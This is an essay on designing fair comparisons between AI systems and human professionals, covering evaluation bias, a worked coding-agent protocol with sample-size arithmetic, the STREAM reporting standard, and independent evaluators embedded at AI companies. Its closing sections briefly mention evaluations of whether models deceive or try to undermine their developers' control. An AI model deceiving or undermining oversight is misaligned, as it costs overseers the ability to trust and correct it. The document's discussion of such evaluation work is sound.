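The ban on reference works may have hidden some of what the doctors could do. Cognitive scientists, following the linguist Noam Chomsky, distinguish competence, which is what a person, animal or machine knows, from performance, which is what it does when tested. Someone who once says "I swimmed yesterday" by mistake still knows the past tense of "swim". Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers who compare people with machines often ignore this distinction, although psychologists who study infants and animals depend on it.

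Unequal constraints can make a machine look worse than it is. Researchers found patterns of visual noise that image-recognition programs confidently labelled "crossword puzzle" or "armadillo". The programs had to choose from a fixed list of labels and could not answer "black and white bars on a swirling background", but many people took the labels as proof that the programs see nothing like we do. When Zhou and Firestone gave people the same kind of restricted choice, their answers agreed with the programs' more often than chance would predict, so part of the apparent difference came from restricting the programs' answers.

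Uneven rules can also make a machine look better. Firestone notes that game-playing programs often have a constant view of the whole map and faster reactions than any person. AlphaStar had such a view in its first matches, and someone who knew only the scores might have credited all of its success to strategy.

Removing a constraint doesn't always remove the difference in performance between people and machines. Firestone describes tests in which image-recognition networks had to decide whether two simple shapes were the same. People and networks had the same two answers to choose from, and the pictures were clear enough for both. On one of these problems, people needed six examples, while the best network was still near chance after a million. Once the obvious obstacles are gone, a remaining failure is much better evidence that the ability is missing. Those networks are old, but the same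 reasoning applies to newer systems.

Critics can also misjudge human ability. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner warns against scoring machines by an inflated idea of what people can do, a bias he calls "anthropofabulation". The 21 doctors' results help correct this bias, since the best of them solved only 41% of the cases.

### Do only results count?

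Some people think it is a mistake to hold a program back in a test to search for hidden competence, because a program that answers faster and remembers more will also do so at work. Canaan and colleagues cite Haomiao Huang, who made this argument about AlphaStar's precise control of its units. Huang argued that DeepMind wanted methods for solving real problems, and that such problems call for a program that makes full use of its own strengths. Canaan and colleagues partly agree, noting that fast actions and access to vast amounts of information may seem unfair in a game and still be very desirable elsewhere.

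I'd-like-to-know questions about the mind matter little to a hospital or a factory, and for them the argument is mostly right.

A win that depends on an advantage supports a claim about ability only if the machine will still have that advantage in practical use. A diagnostic system can use its stored medical knowledge in the clinic. But Watson's electronic signal that the buzzers were live had no use outside a television studio, and a robot in a warehouse gets no data feed listing the exact state of every object around it.

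If a test lets a machine use its stored knowledge because the machine will have it at work, the test should let a doctor use textbooks, a search engine and colleagues for the same reason. A test that lets only the machine keep its usual resources measures neither raw ability nor results in practice.

### What people said about Deep Blue

Before Kasparov played Deep Blue in 1997, *Newsweek* put the match on its cover as "The Brain's Last Stand". Schaeffer and Plaat recall articles that compared the effect of a Deep Blue victory on humanity's self-image to that of Galileo's and Darwin's work. They thought the press had exaggerated the story, because beating the champion was easy compared with the practical problems AI researchers were trying to solve.

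Canaan and colleagues found a *Weekly Standard* article, "Be Afraid", that dismissed the machine's play in game 1 as mere calculation but saw creativity and humanity in game 2, though the same program had played both games within two days. The article also imagined machines with consciousness and free will. A writer in *The New York Times* speculated that successors called "Deeper Blue" and "Deepest Blue" might one day want to be famous.

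Kasparov wrote in *Time* that the machine's play in game 2 could mark a revolution in computer science and earn the team a Nobel Prize.

Some developers were more careful. Canaan and colleagues note that the Deep Blue team's paper makes no speculative claims about the future of AI. Gerald Tesauro, who wrote TD-Gammon, suggested robot control and financial trading as possible uses for his method but warned that scarce data might limit it there. The AlphaGo developers were less restrained in their paper's comparison with the strongest human players. Companies also gain from bigger claims. IBM estimated that the 1997 match had brought it $500 million of free publicity.

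### From a quiz win to medicine

Watson's win at *Jeopardy!* was poor evidence that the program could advise on cancer treatment. A *Jeopardy!* clue has one short answer, which usually appears in an encyclopedia, but a cancer patient's history is spread over years of notes and scans, and specialists may disagree about the best treatment.

Equal buzzers would have made the match a better test of who knew more trivia, but we would still have learned almost nothing from it about ability in oncology.

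### Being right about the direction and wrong about the date

Doubts about the rules of machines' first wins can look petty in hindsight if machines were going to win anyway. Chess programs were beating world champions on terms generous to the humans within a decade of Deep Blue's win. Google's systems needed days for the 2024 mathematical olympiad but met the students' time limit a year later. The software researcher Martin Monperrus writes that AI now dominates chess and Go, and that matching human performance on most digital tasks, once a frontier for machines, is now "a floor".

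The objection is partly right, and simple arithmetic shows how far. Suppose that uneven rules are worth u points to the machine, and that the machine gains g points a year on the best people. It will then start winning

u / g

years before it is really the stronger side. If the rules are worth 100 Elo points and the machine gains 50 a year, the headline comes two years early. If it gains only 5 a year, the headline comes twenty years early. Where progress is fast, uneven rules don't distort the date by much.

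The 1997 match did not establish that Deep Blue was the better player at the time, and what happened in 2006 does not change that. The broader claim that computers were overtaking people at chess was correct. Later wins confirm this kind of claim about a trend, but they do not make the first win better evidence. A prediction with no deadline is also hard to get wrong, so being right deserves only modest credit.

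A series of results under stable rules is better evidence of a trend than any single win. If an uneven rule is worth the same number of points every year, it doesn't affect the change in score from one year to the next. The forecasting bots nearly closed their gap with the professionals in about a year, and a constant advantage can't explain that change.

Machines have not won under every set of rules. KataGo still lost to attackers who could study it, and OpenAI Five never played the Dota 2 champions with the full set of heroes available.

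In medicine, too, recent evidence favours the machines. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports on a study in *Science* that included real cases from a Boston emergency department. Researchers graded diagnoses at three points between the patient's arrival and admission to the hospital, and an OpenAI model matched and often outperformed doctors. A summary for clinicians, epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026), still recommends using such models only alongside doctors until researchers have tested them on new patients as they arrive.

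That study appeared fifteen years after Watson's quiz win and tested a different kind of program. An error of fifteen years may have been small for someone speculating in 2011 about the future of medicine, but timing would have been the main concern for a hospital buying a system that year to use on its own patients.

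## What should a fair comparison protocol require?

A hospital that wants to know whether a diagnostic system beats its own doctors needs a comparison designed to answer that question. Under a fair protocol, organizers first write down the claim they are testing, then fix the conditions it depends on, let outsiders check those conditions and publish every run. Existing standards give good advice about human participants but much less about changes to the machine or who should referee. In late 2026, AI companies began to give outside evaluators deeper access, though mainly to study safety rather than to compare models with people.

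### Eight steps in order

1. Write the claim first. It should name the tasks, the people, the conditions and the result that would count against it, and an outsider should hold a dated copy. Otherwise the evaluator can wait for the scores and then choose a claim that fits them.
2. Fix the time, tools, information, attempts and cost for both sides, including how many copies of the program may run at once.
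3. Freeze the system, or log every change to it. If developers repair it halfway through, the final score mixes the results of two systems. Chess has precedents: officials had to log every action on the machine during play in 2003, according to the rules that ChessBase published, and in 2006 the arbiter replayed each opening on a copy delivered in advance, according to ChessPro.
4. Decide what each side may learn about the other and about the tasks. Neither the participants nor the developers should have seen the tasks. If the claim is that nobody can beat the system, people also need a chance to study it.
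5. Choose participants who fit the claim, and pay them enough to make a real effort.
6. Appoint referees who work for neither side, and don't tell graders who produced which answer.
7. Report the uncertainty of each score and of the difference between them.
8. Publish every run, including failures and unofficial ones.

The last step matters because luck produces some wins. Suppose that a system is exactly as good as the people it faces, and its developer holds ten independent comparisons. In each one, the system has a 2.5% chance of a lead large enough to pass the usual significance test. The chance of at least one such lead is

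1 − 0.975¹⁰ ≈ 22%.

A developer who published only the best of the ten would then have more than a one in five chance of announcing a lead that doesn't exist.

Who should take part depends on the claim being tested. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. That sample suits a claim about people in general but not one about programmers. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) reproduces a more flexible requirement from the US standards agency NIST, that participants represent the relevant population.

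Pay should also match the participants' expertise and the work involved. McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example of good reporting in which biology experts earn $200 an hour, plus a bonus of $50 to $200 if they score above 60%. In *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) describe a real study that paid members of the public about $15 an hour, after a pilot to find out how long the tasks took. They also advise against testing members of the research team, who have their own ideas about how to do the task.

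### Removing differences that the claim doesn't concern

The study by Cowley and colleagues shows how an evaluator can carry out the second step. They wanted to know how well people and an image-recognition program could learn a new category of objects from a single example. People have an irrelevant advantage because they have already seen a huge variety of objects, and an irrelevant disadvantage because they forget images that a program can store perfectly.

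The researchers therefore used computer-generated nonsense objects and labelled the categories with letters. During the test, they showed people blurred reminders of the examples. They analysed data from 134 people, after checking that participants had paid attention.

| Category | People, easy items | Program, easy items | People, hard items | Program, hard items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples | 94.6% | 92.7% | 71.9% | 79.6% |
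| One example | 95.8% | 54.4% | 70.4% | 36.7% |

With five examples, the program was nearly as accurate as people on easy items and more accurate on hard ones, so the test format can't easily explain why it did so much worse with one example. Cowley and colleagues attribute the drop to how this basic program handled categories with unequal numbers of examples. Their result therefore doesn't show that machines in general learn poorly from one example.

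The reminders may have helped people too much. Cowley and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have simply compared each new object with the blurred images. An aid that removes one disadvantage can also create an advantage, and a pilot is an easy way to check for this before the main test.

### Why a comparison needs two arms

An evaluator who has the resources should run at least two arms, which are versions of the comparison with different conditions. In the matched arm, people and machines work under the same conditions. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* recommends giving both the same instructions, answer format and access to tools.

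Matching conditions can also take away tools that one side normally depends on, as when Microsoft's diagnostic test barred doctors from using reference works. So in the best-effort arm, each side works in the way that suits it best, and the evaluator records what each side used.

| Matched arm | Best-effort arm | How to read the result |
|---|---|---|
| Machine leads | Machine leads | The lead doesn't depend on one particular set of limits |
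| Machine leads | People lead | The matched limits held people back more, so the claim must name those limits |
| People lead | Machine leads | The machine's lead depends on extra resources, so the claim should be about the whole system and its budget |
| People lead | People lead | The machine has not shown that it is better in either sense |

When the two arms give different results, which one is more useful depends on what the reader needs to know. A matched arm with a short deadline may tell more to someone who needs a program repaired by this afternoon, and the other arm may tell more to someone planning a project for next month.

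If the arms' results disagree, the evaluator also can't tell which condition caused the disagreement, because the arms differ in several ways at once. To find out, the evaluator could repeat part of the matched arm with one change, such as giving both sides internet access.

### A worked example for a coding agent

Suppose that a company wants to show that its new coding agent, Agent X, is better than professional programmers at repairing unfamiliar software. The evaluator asks for a narrower claim:

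Given four hours and one submission, Agent X repairs a larger share of faults in Python programs than professional programmers who are new to the code.

Before the test, the company agrees to drop the claim if the 95% range for the difference includes zero. The programmers have at least five years' experience and earn $100 an hour, plus a bonus for each correct repair. The faults come from private software, so neither side can have seen the solutions. The company does not change the agent during the test.

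| Condition | Matched arm, both sides | Best-effort arm, agent | Best-effort arm, programmers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per fault | 4 hours | 16 hours | 16 working hours |
| Copies or people | One | Up to 20 copies | One person, who may consult a colleague |
| Information | Code, fault report and some tests | The same, plus the program's full history | The same, plus the program's full history |
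| Tools | Editor, software to run the tests, offline documentation | Any tools the company supplies, and the internet | Their own computers and the internet, but no AI |
| Practice | Two sample faults | Two sample faults | Two sample faults |
| Submissions | One | One | One |
| Cost | Recorded | Recorded | Recorded |

The programmers may not use AI in either arm. The evaluator could add an uplift study with a third group that uses the agent.

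A referee runs hidden tests on every repair. Two other programmers, who don't know who wrote the repair, then check that it doesn't break anything else. Before they see the code, the referee removes the comments, because people and models often write them differently, and runs all the code through the same formatting program.

#### How many faults are enough?

The evaluator wants to be able to tell a 60% success rate from a 50% one. The usual test at the 95% level requires a difference of at least 1.96 standard errors. The evaluator also wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if the true rates are 60% and 50%. This adds 0.84 standard errors. The number of independent tasks per side is then

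n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 385.

The two products in the middle measure how much single results vary on each side. Fewer tasks are needed to detect a larger gap. To tell 70% from 50%, about 91 tasks per side would be enough.

The tasks also have to be independent. If the agent tries the same 39 faults ten times each, it makes 390 attempts, but the evaluator still learns about only 39 faults. The same problem arises when one programmer repairs several faults, because a strong programmer will tend to succeed at all of them. Suppose that each programmer repairs five, and that results from the same person have a correlation of 0.1. The variance on the human side then grows by a factor of

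1 + (5 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.4,

and the number of tasks per side rises from 385 to about 463.

The evaluator can save some of this effort by giving both sides the same faults, since both will probably find some of them easy and others hard. If exactly one side succeeds on 30% of the faults and the gap is still ten points, the number falls to about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 − 0.10²) / 0.10² ≈ 228.

The evaluator doesn't know that 30% in advance, though, so 385 is a safer plan if each programmer repairs only one fault.

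#### Reporting a split result

Suppose that in the matched arm, the agent repairs 231 of 385 faults and the programmers repair 193. The lead is about 10 points, and its standard error is

√((0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 385) ≈ 0.036.

Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 7 points. The company could report the result in one sentence:

Agent X and professional programmers without AI were tested on 385 faults in Python programs new to both sides. Both had four hours, one submission and no internet access. Agent X repaired 60% of the faults and the programmers repaired 50%, a lead of 10 points (95% range: 3 to 17).

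The best-effort arm has only 100 faults because each one takes four times as long. The agent repairs 70 and the programmers repair 85, a human lead of 15 points with a 95% range of 4 to 26. The gap shifts 25 points in the programmers' favor between the arms, with a standard error of about 7, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

The claim about four hours is still correct, but the company shouldn't shorten it to "Agent X is better than programmers," and it should publish the second result beside the first. The programmers presumably gained more from the extra time or the internet than the agent did from its extra copies. A test that changed only the time would help separate those explanations.

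### What existing standards leave out

Three of the 28 criteria in STREAM, the reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, concern the human baseline. A company has to describe the participants and any differences between their test and the model's. It also has to report the uncertainty of the human scores, how much time and what resources people had, how it motivated them, and how long they spent on a typical question.

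The company's own report on the model has to include all of this, even if someone else tested the people, so that readers don't have to search an older paper to find out who the "experts" were.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all published before STREAM existed. At least one report fully met eight of the 23 criteria. Another eight were met only partly, and no report met the other seven. In particular, none gave concrete conditions under which the company would have reached a different conclusion, and stating those conditions is the purpose of writing the claim first. Three reports from one spring can't show how companies report today, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was becoming more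 detailed.

The Gemini report left out human scores, although other researchers had published them. Reed and colleagues added those scores to Google's chart, which then showed the model ahead of the experts on three of six tests and possibly level on the other three.

One of those six comparisons was uneven. On a virology test, the model had to pick one correct answer, while the experts had taken a harder version that required them to pick every correct answer. Reed and colleagues disclose this in a note to the chart. The choice of version can greatly affect a comparison. OpenAI's o3 and its older model o1 both scored 59% on the easier version, but o3 led by 44% to 35% on the harder one. STREAM requires companies to disclose such a difference but not to remove it.

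McCaslin and colleagues also cite the checklist by Wei and colleagues (2025) for advice on running the human test. An evaluator should calculate in advance how many people to recruit, avoid a biased sample, make the test comfortable for people to use, and provide enough time and incentives. This advice goes beyond disclosure, but it concerns the human side, so an evaluator could follow all of it and still let the developer change the model between tasks.

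The table compares STREAM and the framework by Cowley and colleagues with the eight steps.

| Step | STREAM | Cowley and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Claim first | Report what would have changed the conclusion, and whether the company registered this in advance | Not covered |
| Same conditions | Report differences between the two tests | Match the tasks and limit irrelevant differences |
| Frozen system | Name the version tested and compare it with the released one | Not covered |
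| Knowledge of the tasks | No separate criterion | Control for past experience |
| Participants and pay | Report both | Choose a suitable group and pay fairly |
| Referees and blind grading | Report whether grading was blind; outsiders vouch for secret details | Ethics review, but no referee |
| Uncertainty | Report it for both sides | Report it for people and compare the sides statistically |
| Every run | Report the number of runs and results under other major conditions | Not covered |

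STREAM covers more of the steps, but only as things to report. Cowley and colleagues give more help with designing a fair test, though they acknowledge that their framework concentrates on bias for or against people and leaves bias for or against the machine to others. An evaluator could reasonably use their framework to plan a test and STREAM to write it up. The remaining gaps mostly concern limits on the developer, which would require freezing the system, using a referee and publishing every run.

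Research conferences don't fill these gaps either. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026) compares 22 known concerns about evaluations with the checklists that authors complete for ACL and NeurIPS, two major AI conferences. It finds that 14 of the concerns have no targeted question in either checklist.

### Cost, secrecy and speed

Companies can object that such tests cost too much. In the example, the matched arm needs 385 × 4 = 1,540 hours of programmers' time, which costs $154,000 before bonuses. The best-effort arm adds $160,000. If each attempt by the agent costs $10, its side of the matched arm costs less than $4,000, so almost all of the money goes to people.

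That is a lot of money for a university group, but not for a company whose product may compete with programmers. An evaluator with less money could use the same faults for both sides, leave out the second arm, or test only for a large gap. STREAM lets a company omit human scores if it explains why and offers another way to interpret the model's result. This seems reasonable, as long as the company does not also claim that its model beats people.

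Companies have stronger reasons to withhold details about some tests than others. Questions about biological weapons could help an attacker, so STREAM lets a company withhold dangerous details if it shows them to an independent body that publicly vouches for them. A test of coding agents needs much less secrecy, because a company can publish how many copies ran, how many attempts they made and what the attempts cost customers without revealing how it built the model. The tasks should stay secret while the evaluator still uses them, but the referee can keep them and publish a few examples.

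The third objection is that a company may release a new model before anyone finishes testing the old one. The evaluator can avoid most of this delay by testing people first. Recruiting programmers and collecting their repairs may take months, but the agent can attempt all the repairs in a few days. If the referee keeps the faults sealed, each new model can take the same test soon after the company finishes building it.

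Human scores go out of date, as the dispute over ForecastBench's 2024 scores showed. The evaluator should collect new ones when programmers' tools change noticeably. Repeated use of a test also gives a developer more chances to learn the tasks or publish only its best result, so the evaluator should run the tests and count the attempts. If the developer changes the model after the test, the score applies to the version tested, and STREAM requires an estimate of how much the released version differs.

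### How far independent refereeing goes today

Outside organisations have used their own methods to test some of OpenAI's models before release since GPT-4, according to OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing*. For GPT-5, the tests included METR's time horizon, which is close to a comparison with people.

Outside testers traditionally had limited access and limited rights to publish. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the terms of a review that METR published in October. METR relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have removed any part of the review or blocked it. Anthropic did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change their conclusions. But if a company can block unfavorable reviews, readers should trust the favorable ones less, because they can't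 know how many others the company blocked.

Anthropic changed these terms for later work. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it announced that it had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's, and wrote that evaluators should have relevant expertise and should not own shares in the company they assess. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto its findings. The company can still require some redactions, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes.

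METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concerns how much AI speeds up the company's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe in general terms what was missing. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement of it.

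METR was also free to disagree with Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This public disagreement is better evidence of METR's independence than a promise in an announcement.

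OpenAI followed in November with four outside assessors, named in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their work is narrower in scope. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine their developers' control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which look for behaviour such as deception.

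Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Apollo's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may tell readers so.

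Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but argues it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the pilot as much more restrictive than that promise. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's part resembles contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Such work may be useful, but a contractor who helps improve a system is a poor choice to referee a contest in which that system competes.

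Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version of a model misses dangers that arise while a company trains it or uses it internally. A referee comparing a model with people has a different purpose and needs less access than an embedded evaluator. A frozen copy of the model, the complete logs and a record of the computing power used would cover most of the conditions on the machine's side.

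An evaluator already working inside a company could check those things fairly easily. At the 2025 informatics olympiad, for example, they could have confirmed that OpenAI's online entry had no human help. People outside the company should also be able to repeat the result. EconoTimes cites Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, as saying that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

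Today, a company negotiates the terms with an evaluator it has chosen, and nobody represents the human side. In Kasparov's 2003 match, by contrast, both he and the program's team had to accept the experts who settled disputes. For a comparison with programmers, a professional association could help choose the referee and check that the tools, time and pay are reasonable. The association would have its own interest in the result, as the company does.
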